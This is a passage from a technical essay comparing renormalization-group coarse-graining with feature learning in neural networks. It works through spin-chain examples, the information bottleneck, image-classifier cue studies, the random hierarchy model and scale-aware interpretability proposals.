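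The modes also differ from the features that hidden units compute. Jefferson and colleagues call the φ_k "feature modes", but describe them as "an inert property" of the lazy network, since the kernel and the input distribution determine them before training starts. Training changes only the coefficients f_k, which specify how much of each mode the final function contains. The RG of Peraza Coppola and colleagues is therefore a literal RG for the functions that networks learn when their interactions are weak, subject to the reservation about the changing map. The claim that one hidden layer is a coarse-grained version of the layer before it would need a different calculation, with the activations of the hidden units as its variables.

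## Testing which information survives

Every coarse-graining loses a calculable amount of information. Apenko (2009), in *Information Theory and Renormalization Group Flows*, defines the loss in one RG step as the conditional entropy of the removed variables given the kept ones. This is the average number of extra bits needed to restore the removed variables from the kept ones. For the chain of spins at K = 1, decimation loses 0.31 bits per removed spin, because a spin whose two neighbours agree usually agrees with them. If the spins are independent (K = 0), it loses 1 bit per removed spin.

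However, two steps can lose the same number of bits and keep quite different ones. The comparison with feature learning depends on whether an RG step keeps the bits that a trained network needs.

### The target in renormalization

Lin and colleagues argue that an RG step makes sense only after one has chosen the quantities of interest. A physicist who averages over blocks of a magnet has already chosen to study long-wavelength properties, such as the overall magnetization, and treats the discarded detail as noise. Lin and colleagues therefore compare RG to supervised learning, with large-scale properties as the labels, whereas Mehta and Schwab had connected it with unsupervised learning. Most learning tasks have other targets, such as the species of an animal or the topic of a text.

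Lin and colleagues treat RG as a special case in their more general account of how deep networks discard information. Suppose a picture is generated by a chain of random steps. The label "cat" or "dog" leads to a body shape and a posture, these lead to an image, and further steps shift the image and add a background. A statistic of the picture is sufficient if it retains everything the picture reveals about the label. Lin and colleagues prove that one can compute sufficient statistics by going back up the chain one step at a time, discarding at each stage what the corresponding random step added. This may be fine detail, but it may also be the background, which is often the coarsest thing in the picture.

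Their example from cosmology has the same structure. The Planck satellite collected about 10¹² numbers, which cosmologists reduce to sky maps, then to a single map of the microwave background, then to a power spectrum of about 10⁴ numbers, and then to about ten cosmological parameters. The full reduction shrinks the data by a factor of about 100 billion, yet it uses small scales as well as large ones, because the power spectrum records the strength of the fluctuations at each angular scale.

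Lin and colleagues also describe a toy model of images in which RG does extract the right features. Let φ(r) be the brightness at point r, and let the probability of an image be proportional to exp(−H), where

H = ∫ [ y₀ φ² + y₁ (∇φ)² + y₂ (∇²φ)² + … ] d²r.

Different classes of image have different couplings, and the classifier has to infer the class from the image. The coupling y₀ penalizes any departure from average brightness, y₁ penalizes slopes, and y₂ penalizes curvature, which is greatest in fine detail. An RG step averages each block of b × b pixels and treats the block as a new pixel. Measured in the new pixels, the area element contributes a factor b² and each of the 2i derivatives in the term with y_i contributes a factor 1/b. Hence

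y_i′ = b^(2−2i) y_i.

With b = 2, three steps multiply y₀ by 64, leave y₁ unchanged and divide y₂ by 64. If the classes differ in y₀, a classifier can work from the averaged image and lose little.

Now suppose that the classes differ only in y₂, like two fabrics with the same shading but different weaves. In one class y₂ is zero, and in the other it is large enough to halve the variance of the finest waves in the image (we can neglect y₀). After three steps, the finest remaining waves are eight times as long, and at that wavelength the variances of the two classes differ by only 1.6 per cent. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has shrunk to 32 × 32, and a variance estimated from 1,024 values has a statistical error of about 4 per cent, so we can no longer reliably tell the class from a single image. The coupling y₂ is RG-irrelevant but task-relevant, so translating "RG-irrelevant" as "noise" fails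 for this label.

### A label that depends on every spin

A second example is simple enough to solve exactly. It has 27 independent spins, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is their product. The label is therefore +1 if an even number of spins are −1, a property computer scientists call parity.

One step of the majority rule divides the spins into nine blocks of three and replaces each block with its majority value. A block with majority +1 contains either three +1s, whose product is +1, or two +1s and one −1, whose product is −1. The first case has one arrangement and the second has three, all equally likely, so the average product is −1/2. For a block with majority −1, it is +1/2. Because the blocks are independent, the average label for a given set of majorities is (−1/2)⁹, or −1/512, times the product of the majorities. The best possible guess is therefore right with probability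 ½(1 + 1/512), or 50.1 per cent, after one step. A second step lowers this to 50.01 per cent.

Keeping only every second spin lowers the best possible accuracy further, to exactly 50 per cent, because the removed spins are fair coin flips independent of the kept ones. Removing even one spin would have the same result.

A rule that works in blocks can still preserve the product label. If we replace each block by the product of its spins, 27 spins become nine, then three, then one, and the last spin is the label. This rule loses 18 bits in the first step, as many as the majority rule. The table gives the best possible accuracy after one step of each rule, for the product label and for a label that is the majority of all 27 spins.

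| Rule | Spins left | Label: product of all spins | Label: majority of all spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of each block | 9 | 50.1% | 85% |
| Every second spin | 13 or 14 | 50% | 75% |
| Product of each block | 9 | 100% | 58% |

The two block rules also differ in which perturbations are RG-relevant. If each spin has a small average value m, the majority rule turns m into (3m − m³)/2, and the product rule turns it into m³. Both rules have a fixed point at m = 0, but a small perturbation from it grows under the majority rule and shrinks under the product rule. Starting from m = 0.1, three steps of the majority rule give 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33, while two steps of the product rule give 0.001 and 10⁻⁹.

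A deep network can easily represent the product. Lin and colleagues show that one multiplication takes about four neurons, so the 26 multiplications needed here take about 104. Finding the right weights is much harder, because parity is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent. Any function of 26 or fewer of the spins is uncorrelated with the label, so a network that computes the product of only some of the spins does no better than chance, and training provides almost no signal about how to improve it. The example proves that an RG step can destroy a label completely, but it gives no reason to think that an ordinary trained network would preserve this one.

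### What Schwab and Mehta defended

In a 2016 version of their paper, Lin and colleagues also disputed the exact mapping between RBMs and variational RG. They argued that a coarse-graining can preserve the free energy without reproducing the microscopic distribution, and gave a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they agreed with the general statement and had never claimed otherwise. Kadanoff and his collaborators had already warned that an accurate free energy does not guarantee accurate values for quantities derived from it.

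According to Schwab and Mehta, the mapping depends on a stronger requirement, the trace condition:

Σ_h exp T(v, h) = 1 for every v.

A single visible spin illustrates the difference between preserving the free energy and satisfying the trace condition. Suppose the spin is up or down with equal probability in the data. If the sum over h is 1.5 when the spin is up and 0.5 when it is down, the sum still averages to 1, so the free energy is unchanged, but the model has the spin up 75 per cent of the time. The trace condition excludes this case because it requires the sum to be 1 for both values of the spin. The counterexample violates the condition in the same way, so it does not refute the mapping. Schwab and Mehta acknowledged that a typo in their original paper, which made the two requirements look equivalent, may have contributed to the misunderstanding. The July 2017 version of the paper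 by Lin and colleagues no longer contains the counterexample.

The reply is convincing on this point, but Schwab and Mehta wrote that they "will not comment on the other claims" about RG and neural networks, which include the argument about targets.

The trace condition cannot refute that argument, because it only requires exp T to be some conditional probability of h given v. If every hidden unit is a fair coin flip, independent of v, the condition holds exactly, but the hidden layer contains no information about the data. The information an RBM's hidden units retain depends on its training.

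*Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* (2020) examines what one such network retained, an RBM with 80 × 80 visible units and 40 × 40 hidden units trained on 40,000 configurations of the two-dimensional Ising model. A singular value decomposition splits the RBM's weight matrix into pairs of patterns, one visible and one hidden, and gives each pair a strength. The strongest patterns were long waves. The strengths nearly matched those for block averaging with overlapping blocks, when the block size was chosen to give the best match. So an RBM trained without labels can keep roughly the same information as an RG step.

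The same experiment suggests a more general explanation, that the network keeps whatever varies most in its training data. The strong visible patterns spanned nearly the same space as the 200 patterns along which the training data varied most. In a magnet near its critical point, the long waves vary most, so a network that works this way will keep them. If it were trained on data whose largest variations were fine-grained, it would presumably keep the fine-grained detail.

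### Renormalization as compression toward a target

A stronger reply to Lin and colleagues is to accept their premise. If RG needs a target, perhaps RG and supervised learning both compress information toward a target and differ only in what that target is.

The information bottleneck makes this idea precise. It is a method for compressing data X while keeping information about a second variable Y. One looks for the random map from X to a compressed version X̃ that minimizes

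I(X; X̃) − β I(X̃; Y).

The mutual information I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalizes detail, the second rewards information about the target, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. If β is small, the best X̃ retains nothing. As β increases, X̃ starts to retain features one after another, each at a definite threshold value of β.

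Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, identified the target for which this compression agrees with RG. They took X to be one region of a critical system and Y to be everything beyond a buffer zone around it. Their system is a cylinder of circumference L with a buffer of length L_B. The influence of an operator on the far side of the buffer falls off as

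exp(−2πΔ L_B / L),

where Δ = d − y, with d the dimension of space and y the scaling dimension of the corresponding perturbation. The fastest-growing perturbation therefore belongs to the operator whose influence reaches furthest.

In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetization and 1 for the energy. If the buffer is as long as the cylinder's circumference, the exponential is 0.46 for the magnetization and 0.002 for the energy. Mutual information depends on the squares of these factors, so the magnetization is tens of thousands of times more informative about the distant region. Gordon and colleagues prove that with a wide enough buffer, the best strongly compressed description depends on X only through the most RG-relevant operator. They confirmed the predicted threshold numerically for the critical Ising model, and the magnetization was the first feature to appear. Their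 cylinder was only three spins around, so this result tests the derivation more than the behaviour of large systems.

This result supports Lin and colleagues' premise. Gordon and colleagues write that features of any data are "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand". In RG, the task is to predict distant parts of the same system.

Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, allow other targets but assume that X and Y are jointly Gaussian, which makes the problem exactly solvable. X then splits into modes, and each mode enters the compressed description when β reaches one over the share of the mode's variance that Y explains. A mode enters at β = 2 if Y explains half of its variance, and at β = 10 if Y explains a tenth.

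These compressions combine as RG steps do. Compressing with β₁ and then compressing the result with β₂ is the same as compressing once with

β = β₁β₂ / (β₁ + β₂ − 1).

The quantity b = β/(β − 1) multiplies from step to step, as the length factor b does in RG. For example, two steps with β = 2 each have b = 2, so together they have b = 4, which corresponds to β = 4/3. The rule holds for every jointly Gaussian target, including those that have nothing to do with distance.

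The target does determine which modes go first. Kline and Palmer consider a fluctuating field in a random external field and take the external field as Y. A wave with wavenumber q enters at

β(q) = 1 + (t + q²)/η(q),

where t measures the distance from criticality and η(q) is the strength of the external field at that wavenumber. If η is constant, the threshold rises with q. Stronger compression then removes the short waves first, as in RG, and the resulting cutoff differs from one in common use among physicists only by a factor that depends on q. If η(q) is (t + q²)², the threshold becomes 1 + 1/(t + q²), which falls with q. For t = 1 and β = 1.5, the compression keeps the waves with q above 1 and discards all the longer ones. Kline and Palmer warn that this case behaves badly for a truly continuous field and do not pursue it. Another of their examples leads to modes that are neither waves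 nor positions.

### Whether only the target differs

The bottleneck result answers part of the objection. RG and the kind of supervised learning that Lin and colleagues describe both discard information step by step, with a target that determines what to keep. On this view, the texture example shows a difference in targets, since the physicist wants information about the far side of the magnet, while classification depends on the weave of the cloth.

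However, the target in the derivation by Gordon and colleagues also supplies the scale. The exponent Δ describes how quickly information about the far side decreases as the buffer widens. A label is not at any distance from the image, so there is no buffer to widen and no rate of decrease. Replacing the distant region with a label therefore removes the exponents, unless something else takes the place of length, as the mode number of the kernel did in the scheme of Peraza Coppola and colleagues. Kline and Palmer point out a similar limit to their own result. Their b multiplies like a length factor but does not measure length, and they do not derive critical exponents from it because their variables are Gaussian and finite in number.

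Compression toward the surroundings and compression toward the label also differ in what can be done locally. In the example with 27 independent spins, a block has no information about distant spins, so compression toward its surroundings keeps nothing. Compression toward the label also keeps nothing, not even the block's product, if we treat each block separately, because the three spins in a block are independent of the label as long as the other 24 are unknown. The block's product gives a full bit of information about the target only if the target consists of the label and the other 24 spins together.

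A physicist can use the correlations between one block of a magnet and its surroundings to design a good rule for what information to keep from that block, then apply the same rule to every block. When a network has to predict a label, what it should keep from one part of the input may depend on how it will combine that part with the others. The main difference is therefore what the retained information should predict, but switching from the surroundings to a label can also remove the length scale and the local rule.

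### What image classifiers rely on

The examples so far use labels invented to make a point. The comparison might be more accurate for real photographs, if the large-scale information that RG preserves is also what identifies a cat.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one type of visual information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted pictures into 16 categories. To suppress global shape, the researchers cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves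 edges, and colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

A conventionally trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, retained 80 per cent of its original accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without global shape, but only 28 per cent without local shape. People also did worst without local shape, but they retained 76 per cent of their original accuracy.

These results revise an influential earlier finding. Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's shape with a chair's texture. Networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the supposed texture also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants also chose their answers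 from silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. In addition, a forced choice measures which cue a network follows when two conflict, and the network may depend heavily on the other cue in ordinary pictures.

If the networks had relied mainly on texture, they would have been a clear counterexample to the RG comparison. The newer result is less extreme but does not favour the comparison either. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the pieces were about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and about 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. ResNet-50 performed well when only arrangements larger than about 75 pixels were disrupted, and badly when the disruption reached down to about 37. It apparently depended most on information at intermediate scales. Repeated block averaging would preserve the global layout, which this network could mostly do without, and would eventually erase the outlines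 of parts, which it needed.

The inference about scale is rough. A finer grid also creates more artificial edges, with ten internal cuts instead of four, and these may cause errors in a network that wasn't trained on them. The texture filter removed only about half of the energy at high spatial frequencies in the validation pictures, so the 80 per cent accuracy was measured with some fine detail still present. The pictures were also mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so they don't represent difficult cases.

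The experiment measures what information a trained network uses for its answer, which can be less than what its layers contain. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier findings that deeper layers hold information about shape that the classification does not consistently use. Their three categories are also ones that people can name, so the test would not isolate a pattern too faint for anyone to see, even if that pattern were correlated with the label and therefore task-relevant.

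Training strongly affects which scales a network depends on, so the arrangement of its layers does not determine them alone. The same ResNet-50 architecture, trained with a modern recipe, retained 62 per cent of its accuracy without local shape, and a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, retained 65 per cent. Burgert and colleagues also found that models for medical images relied more on colour and that models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Block averaging would preserve broad areas of colour and destroy fine texture, so it would suit some of these tasks much better than others.

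### Spatial frequency and spectral bias

Neural networks do favour low frequencies in a different sense. Gradient descent tends to fit the slowly varying part of a target function before the rapidly varying part, a tendency known as spectral bias. Frequency here describes how quickly the network's output changes across the space of possible inputs, whereas the spatial frequency of an image describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

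The two can be completely different. The sum of the pixels in a row, taken with alternating signs, detects the finest possible stripes, but it is linear in the pixel values and so about as smooth as a function can be. Conversely, the cosine of 50 times the average brightness depends only on the longest wave in the image, but it oscillates about eight times as the brightness goes from 0 to 1. The product of 27 spins changes sign whenever any one of them flips. No function of those spins varies more rapidly, wherever the spins are, so spectral bias is another way to understand why parity is hard to learn by gradient descent.

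For a fully connected network with random weights, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way changes neither the lengths nor the angle. The kernel therefore contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, and spectral bias alone cannot make such a network favour long spatial wavelengths.

The data can create such a preference, however. For a linear kernel, the eigenvalue of a mode equals the variance of the data along the corresponding pattern. In the image model with y₁ alone, a wave eight times as long has 64 times the variance. According to the formula for the average output in the lazy regime, the network needs 64 times as many examples to learn a linear label that depends on the shorter wave as to learn one that depends on the longer wave. A lazy network trained on such images would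 therefore learn the long waves first, and with little data it might look as if it had coarse-grained its input. With enough data it would also learn the short waves, which it could not do if an RG step had removed them from the images.

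## Testing whether the coarse-graining is given or learned

A physicist who applies the majority rule to a magnet chooses the blocks before seeing any configurations. Decimation is also fixed in advance, and it exactly preserves the correlations among the surviving spins for any value of K.

In a network, training produces the rule for what to discard. The rule depends on the training examples, the loss, and the course of training, including the initial weights and when training stops. No theorem guarantees that the resulting layers preserve the large-scale quantities of the input, so researchers have to measure whether they do in each network.

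### What Kadanoff's variational scheme fits

Physicists also fit their rules sometimes. Kadanoff's variational RG, which Mehta and Schwab compared with RBMs, has adjustable parameters λ.

In a softened majority rule, such a parameter, λ, controls how closely the coarse spin follows the majority of its block. For a block of three spins with sum M, the coarse spin is +1 with probability e^(λM)/(e^(λM) + e^(−λM)) and −1 otherwise. At λ = 0, it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. At λ = 1, it matches the majority 88 per cent of the time in blocks split two to one and 99.8 per cent in unanimous blocks. As λ increases further, the rule approaches the strict majority rule.

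Kadanoff's criterion is to choose λ so that the free energy changes as little as possible. With the softened majority rule, the free energy would stay the same at every λ if the sums were done exactly. Exact sums are generally not feasible in two dimensions, so physicists approximate them, for instance by shifting bonds, and choose the λ at which the approximation distorts the free energy least.

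Everything else stays fixed: the number of coarse spins, the assignment of spins to blocks, and the form of the function that couples them. The only input is the Hamiltonian, which the physicist already knows. The best λ may change from one step to the next, but only because K changes, so the new coupling K′ depends on K alone and the flow is well defined.

An RBM has much more freedom because training adjusts a weight between every visible and every hidden unit, so training determines even how the visible units are grouped into blocks. Mehta and Schwab note that networks often have more hidden than visible units, in which case a layer does not reduce the number of variables. Training also minimizes a quantity it has to estimate from a sample, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data's distribution and the model's.

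The RBM's weights would also be a function of K if it had unlimited data from one Hamiltonian and its training procedure always found the same best fit. Unsupervised learning therefore differs from Kadanoff's scheme only in degree. Supervised learning differs more, because the Hamiltonian of the inputs contains no information about the labels.

### A grammar with hidden levels

The random hierarchy model makes the effect of labels easy to follow. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simplified version of how pictures consist of objects, objects of parts, and parts of edges. The model generates a string of symbols from a label in L rounds. The label expands into s high-level symbols, each of these expands into s symbols one level down, and so on, until there are s^L visible symbols.

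Every symbol has m expansions, and the generator picks one at random each time. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols and its own rules, which Cagnetta and colleagues draw at random once and then hold fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so a group of s symbols always determines its parent. The m expansions of one symbol are synonyms, so exchanging one for another changes the visible string but leaves everything higher up, including the label, unchanged.

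A small instance has L = 2, s = 2 and m = 2, with labels A and B, hidden symbols d, e and f, and visible symbols 1, 2 and 3:

- A expands to de or ef, and B to ed or fe.
- d expands to 11 or 23, e to 12 or 31, and f to 22 or 13.

One path leads from A to de to 2312. There are 16 possible strings, eight for each label.

A learner sees the strings and their labels but never the hidden symbols. It can find the synonyms by counting how often each opening pair occurs with each label. The pair 11 opens two strings, 1112 and 1131, and both have label A. The pair 23 also opens two strings, both with label A. The pairs 12 and 31 each open two strings with label A and two with label B, while 22 and 13 open only strings with label B. Grouping the pairs by these frequencies recovers the hidden symbols d, e and f.

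Replacing every pair with its group then turns the 16 strings of four symbols into four strings of two symbols. A second round merges de with ef, and ed with fe. The learner merges 11 with 23, which have no symbol in common, and keeps 11 apart from 12, so it does not group pairs by resemblance.

### Changing the labels but not the data

Now keep the same 16 strings but label them differently, so that A covers de and fe, and B covers ef and ed.

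| Opening pairs | Hidden symbol | Share with label A, original labels | Share with label A, new labels | Closing pairs that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 23 | d | 100% | 100% | 12, 31 |
| 12, 31 | e | 50% | 0% | 11, 13, 22, 23 |
| 13, 22 | f | 0% | 100% | 12, 31 |

Under the new labels, d and f have the same frequencies, so the learner merges them. This is correct because the difference between d and f no longer affects the label. The coarse-graining has changed even though the distribution of the inputs has not. Any rule computed from the inputs' Hamiltonian alone would give the same coarse-graining under both sets of labels.

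In the last column, the learner ignores labels and groups the pairs by their surroundings, which is the natural target in RG. It then merges d and f whatever the labels are. With the original labels, de and fe become the same string although one has label A and the other B, and the same happens to ef and ed. The best possible accuracy in guessing the label drops to 50 per cent.

Gradient descent can carry out the counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse one training step in a network with a single hidden layer that reads only the opening group of symbols and has fixed random output weights a_α, one for each label α. In each hidden unit, the weight attached to a pair changes by

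Σ_α a_α [ N(pair, α)/P − N(pair)/(n_c P) ],

where N counts occurrences among the P training examples and n_c is the number of labels. If we train on all 16 strings with the original labels and a learning rate of 1, the weights for 11 and 23 both change by (a_A − a_B)/16. Those for 22 and 13 change by the opposite amount, and those for 12 and 31 stay the same. All the weights started out equal, so the unit now responds identically to synonyms and differently to pairs from different groups.

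### How many examples the merging takes

With few examples, the learner makes mistakes. If it has seen the pair 12 only in 1222 and 1213, both labelled A, it will merge 12 with 11. The number of examples needed follows from comparing two quantities. The random choice of rules makes the label frequencies of different groups unequal, with a relative spread of (m^L/mv)^(−1/2). A training set of P examples contains a given pair with a given label, at a given position, about P/(n_c m v) times, so the relative sampling error is the inverse square root of this number. The two are equal at

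P* ≈ n_c m^L.

For n_c = m = v = 8, L = 3 and s = 2, there are about 16.8 million strings and P* is 4,096. In a sample of P* strings, each combination of pair and label occurs about eight times at a given position, and the spread and the sampling error are each 35 per cent.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks on such tasks, and the test error fell below a tenth of the chance level at about this number of examples. They also exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how far the activations moved, relative to the distance between the activations for two random inputs. This sensitivity fell towards zero at the same training-set size. Exchanging the lowest-level synonyms stopped mattering from the second layer on, and exchanging synonyms one level higher stopped mattering from the third.

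When the rules were chosen so that no group was correlated with the label, the networks stayed close to chance even when trained on more than 90 per cent of all strings. The product of 27 spins is such a label. Correlation with the label therefore makes the merging possible for these networks, and a hierarchy in the data is not enough without it.

The estimate of P* is heuristic, but Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of it in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. Under mild conditions, a deep convolutional network that learns one layer at a time by gradient descent needs about m^L examples, up to a correction to the exponent that is small compared with L. They prove the result for a single layer and then chain the layers together, and they name the RG as one inspiration for this strategy. The layers learn only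 proxies for the true rules, since labels and strings do not determine the rules in general. In the relabelled grammar, for instance, the labels do not distinguish d from f.

### The same grammar with other training objectives

Networks can also find synonyms without labels, but how hard this is depends heavily on what they have to predict. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, compare three objectives on the random hierarchy model. The first is to predict the label, and the second is to predict a hidden part of the visible string, as language models do. In the third, after each round of merging, the network predicts its own merged symbols from the neighbouring ones.

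They estimate that predicting visible symbols takes about v m^(L+1) examples, because each unresolved rule between a group and the symbol to be predicted multiplies the required number by m. They estimate that predicting merged symbols takes about v m³ examples, however many levels there are. For v = n_c = m = 8 and L = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimates are roughly 260,000 examples with labels, 2.1 million with visible symbols, and 4,096 with merged symbols. In simulations of predicting merged symbols, the measured exponent of m was 3.1 ± 0.3 for a clustering algorithm and about 2.9 for a network trained by gradient descent.

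The proof for the third objective assumes that different hidden symbols have different surroundings, so it does not cover the small grammar above. Even where this assumption holds, the learner cannot recover the last step. The strings de, ef, ed and fe are equally common, and the learner needs labels to tell which two belong together.

Image generators show a similar pattern. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from their training data, needed a number of examples that grew as m^(L+1) in two-level grammars. Their internal representations also became less sensitive to swapping synonyms as the training set grew.

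### Levels and the inferred rule

The levels of the random hierarchy model resemble RG steps. Each round of merging replaces s neighbouring symbols with one and leaves a shorter string of the same kind with one fewer level, so s corresponds to the rescaling factor b. When a network predicts its own merged symbols, each level is as hard to learn as the one before, because the distance to the target, counted in merged symbols, stays the same.

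The merging rule differs from RG's because it is a lookup table that the learner has to infer, and the labels influence which entries the learner merges. The blocks were given in most of these experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues matched the filters of their convolutional networks to the group size s, and Ren and colleagues assume that s is known. Fully connected networks, which have no built-in blocks, also learned the task when s was 2, but they needed about 2^L times as many examples, or about eight times as many for L = 3.

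With enough data, the groups no longer depend on the sample. The label frequencies converge to values that the grammar fixes, so the joint distribution of strings and labels determines the groups. (The section on universal features discusses whether separately trained networks agree on real data.) In this respect a learned rule can be as definite as Kadanoff's λ, but unlike λ it depends on the labels, however much data there is.

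The model is also much tidier than real data, with a fixed tree, no ambiguity and no errors. Cagnetta and colleagues compare it with photographs only once, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They assume m is between 5 and 15 and L = 3, which gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable with what modern networks need. Nobody has measured m or L for photographs, so the agreement is weak evidence.

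### Lazy training and feature learning

In the lazy regime, the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights fix the kernel independently of the labels. The simplest kernel for strings counts the positions at which two strings agree. By this measure, 2312, which has label A under the original labelling, is closer to 2212 (three matches, label B) than to 1112 (two matches, label A). Once a network has merged the synonyms, 2312 and 1112 both become de, while 2212 becomes fe and agrees with them in only one of two positions. Feature learning has changed the kernel so that similarity matches the label better.

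Cagnetta and colleagues compared feature-learning and lazy convolutional networks on two-level grammars with s = 2 and n_c = m = v. They used the same layout for both and took the infinite-width limit for the lazy ones. The feature-learning networks need a number of examples that grows as v³, out of v⁴ possible strings, so a vocabulary of ten symbols would require about 1,000 examples out of 10,000. The error of the lazy networks did not reach zero even when the training set contained nearly every string.

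The two learning curves coincided for small training sets. The lazy kernel can also use correlations between the label and small parts of the input, but it cannot build a second level on top of merged symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues designed this task to reward a hierarchy of features, so the gap may be much smaller on other tasks. They cite earlier work in which lazy convolutional networks efficiently learned targets that are sums of functions of small patches.

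This contrast is a problem for anyone who wants both a literal RG and feature learning. Peraza Coppola and colleagues apply RG to kernel modes, where the coarse-graining is given because the lazy network's kernel determines the modes in advance. In the random hierarchy model, merging synonyms is the whole solution, and a kernel chosen in advance does not contain it. There is no general theory of the coarse-graining map that training produces. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, count interpreting feature-learning mechanisms among the pressing topics in deep learning theory.

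### Looking for scales inside a trained network

If a network learns its own coarse-graining, researchers can try to recover it after training. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme for doing this through interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The paper uses renormalization as a source of questions and requirements for interpretability tools, but does not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory.

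They distinguish implicit coarse-graining, which a network acquires in training, from explicit coarse-graining, which a researcher applies afterwards. Their main example of the implicit kind is diffusion models, where the coarse-graining is partly given and partly learned. The designer sets the sequence of noise levels, which serves as the scale, but training determines what the network represents at each level.

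A sparse autoencoder is an example of the explicit kind. It is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary. With a larger dictionary, one component for scientists may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Dictionary size then acts as a resolution, although it need not correspond to any scale the original network uses.

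Greenspan and colleagues have in mind a tool that would take a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables, such as task performance or a tendency towards some dangerous behaviour, each with an error tolerance. It would return a smaller set of features, ordered by how much they contribute to the observables at that cutoff, and a bound on the influence of the rest. A feature's rank may change with the cutoff, and some features may matter for only one behaviour.

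This ranking is closer to task-relevance than to RG-relevance. Greenspan and colleagues use both kinds of relevance, and acknowledge that we don't know what principles a rescaling in networks would rest on. They also warn of what physicists call dangerously irrelevant perturbations, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour.

### When fine detail is safe to ignore

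The bound on neglected features is what Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales. Write z for the features that the tool keeps, u for those it discards, and X(z, u) for the observable. Fine detail is safe to ignore if

|X(z, u) − X(z, u′)| ≤ ε

for every z and for all values u and u′ that can occur, including rare ones and ones that an adversary has chosen. A small average effect is not enough. Suppose that there are 10,000 discarded features, each of which can move X by 0.001 in either direction. If their signs are random and independent, they typically move X by 0.1 in total. If all the signs line up, they move it by 10. Greenspan and colleagues consider a probabilistic bound reasonably achievable and a strict one preferable.

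In a magnet near its critical point, fine detail drops out because it is RG-irrelevant. In the random hierarchy model, the separation is exact because, given the hidden symbols, the choice among synonyms is independent of everything else. Replacing 11 with its synonym 23 therefore cannot affect the label, and ε is zero. Greenspan and colleagues want a similar property at every scale, with the coarse variables summarizing everything about the finer ones that matters at still coarser scales. Such a separation holds only for a suitable observable X. If X is the first visible symbol, replacing 11 with 23 changes X from 1 to 2.

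A network trained on this grammar may not reproduce the exact separation. Cagnetta and colleagues measured sensitivity as an average over exchanges of synonyms, so a few exchanges could still change the output even if the average is near zero.

Greenspan and colleagues' evidence for real networks is indirect. Kernel eigenvalues often have gaps between them, and activations vary very little in many directions. But a direction with low variance can still have a large effect on the output. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects the output as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 if the next layer multiplies it by a weight 100 times as large. They suggest perturbing the discarded directions and checking whether the observables stay within tolerance. This test could refute a claimed separation, but passing it would not establish a bound for untried perturbations.

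They have not yet demonstrated a separation of scales in a trained network. They have also left their two proposed products for future work: a toy model of renormalization in networks and a general tool for extracting features at several scales. They expect guarantees to come first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" between networks and physical systems.

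Greenspan and colleagues recommend developing these tools on synthetic data with a known hierarchy, and the random hierarchy model would allow a demanding test. A tool applied to networks trained on the small grammar should keep d and f apart under the original labels and merge them under the new ones, even though the strings are the same.

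## Testing for a repeated map and a fixed point across layers

A merging rule becomes an RG flow only if it is applied repeatedly to its own output. Networks come closest to this before training, when the weights in every layer come from the same distribution.

### Two inputs in an untrained network

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) followed pairs of inputs through wide networks with random weights. Each layer has N units, and each unit applies a nonlinear function φ. The weights have mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases have variance σ_b².

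A unit receives a sum of many independent random terms. The values h and h′ that it receives for the two inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian, and we can describe them by their mean squares and their correlation c. The next layer combines φ(h) with fresh random weights, so the mean square q changes to

q_next = σ_w² E[φ(h)²] + σ_b²,

where E is the Gaussian average. In networks with φ = tanh and 1,000 units per layer, q came close to a fixed value q*, often within four layers. From then on, the correlation follows a map of one variable:

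c_next = (σ_w² E[φ(h)φ(h′)] + σ_b²) / q*.

Every layer applies this same map. It has a fixed point at c = 1, because identical inputs stay identical, and its slope there is

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(h)²].

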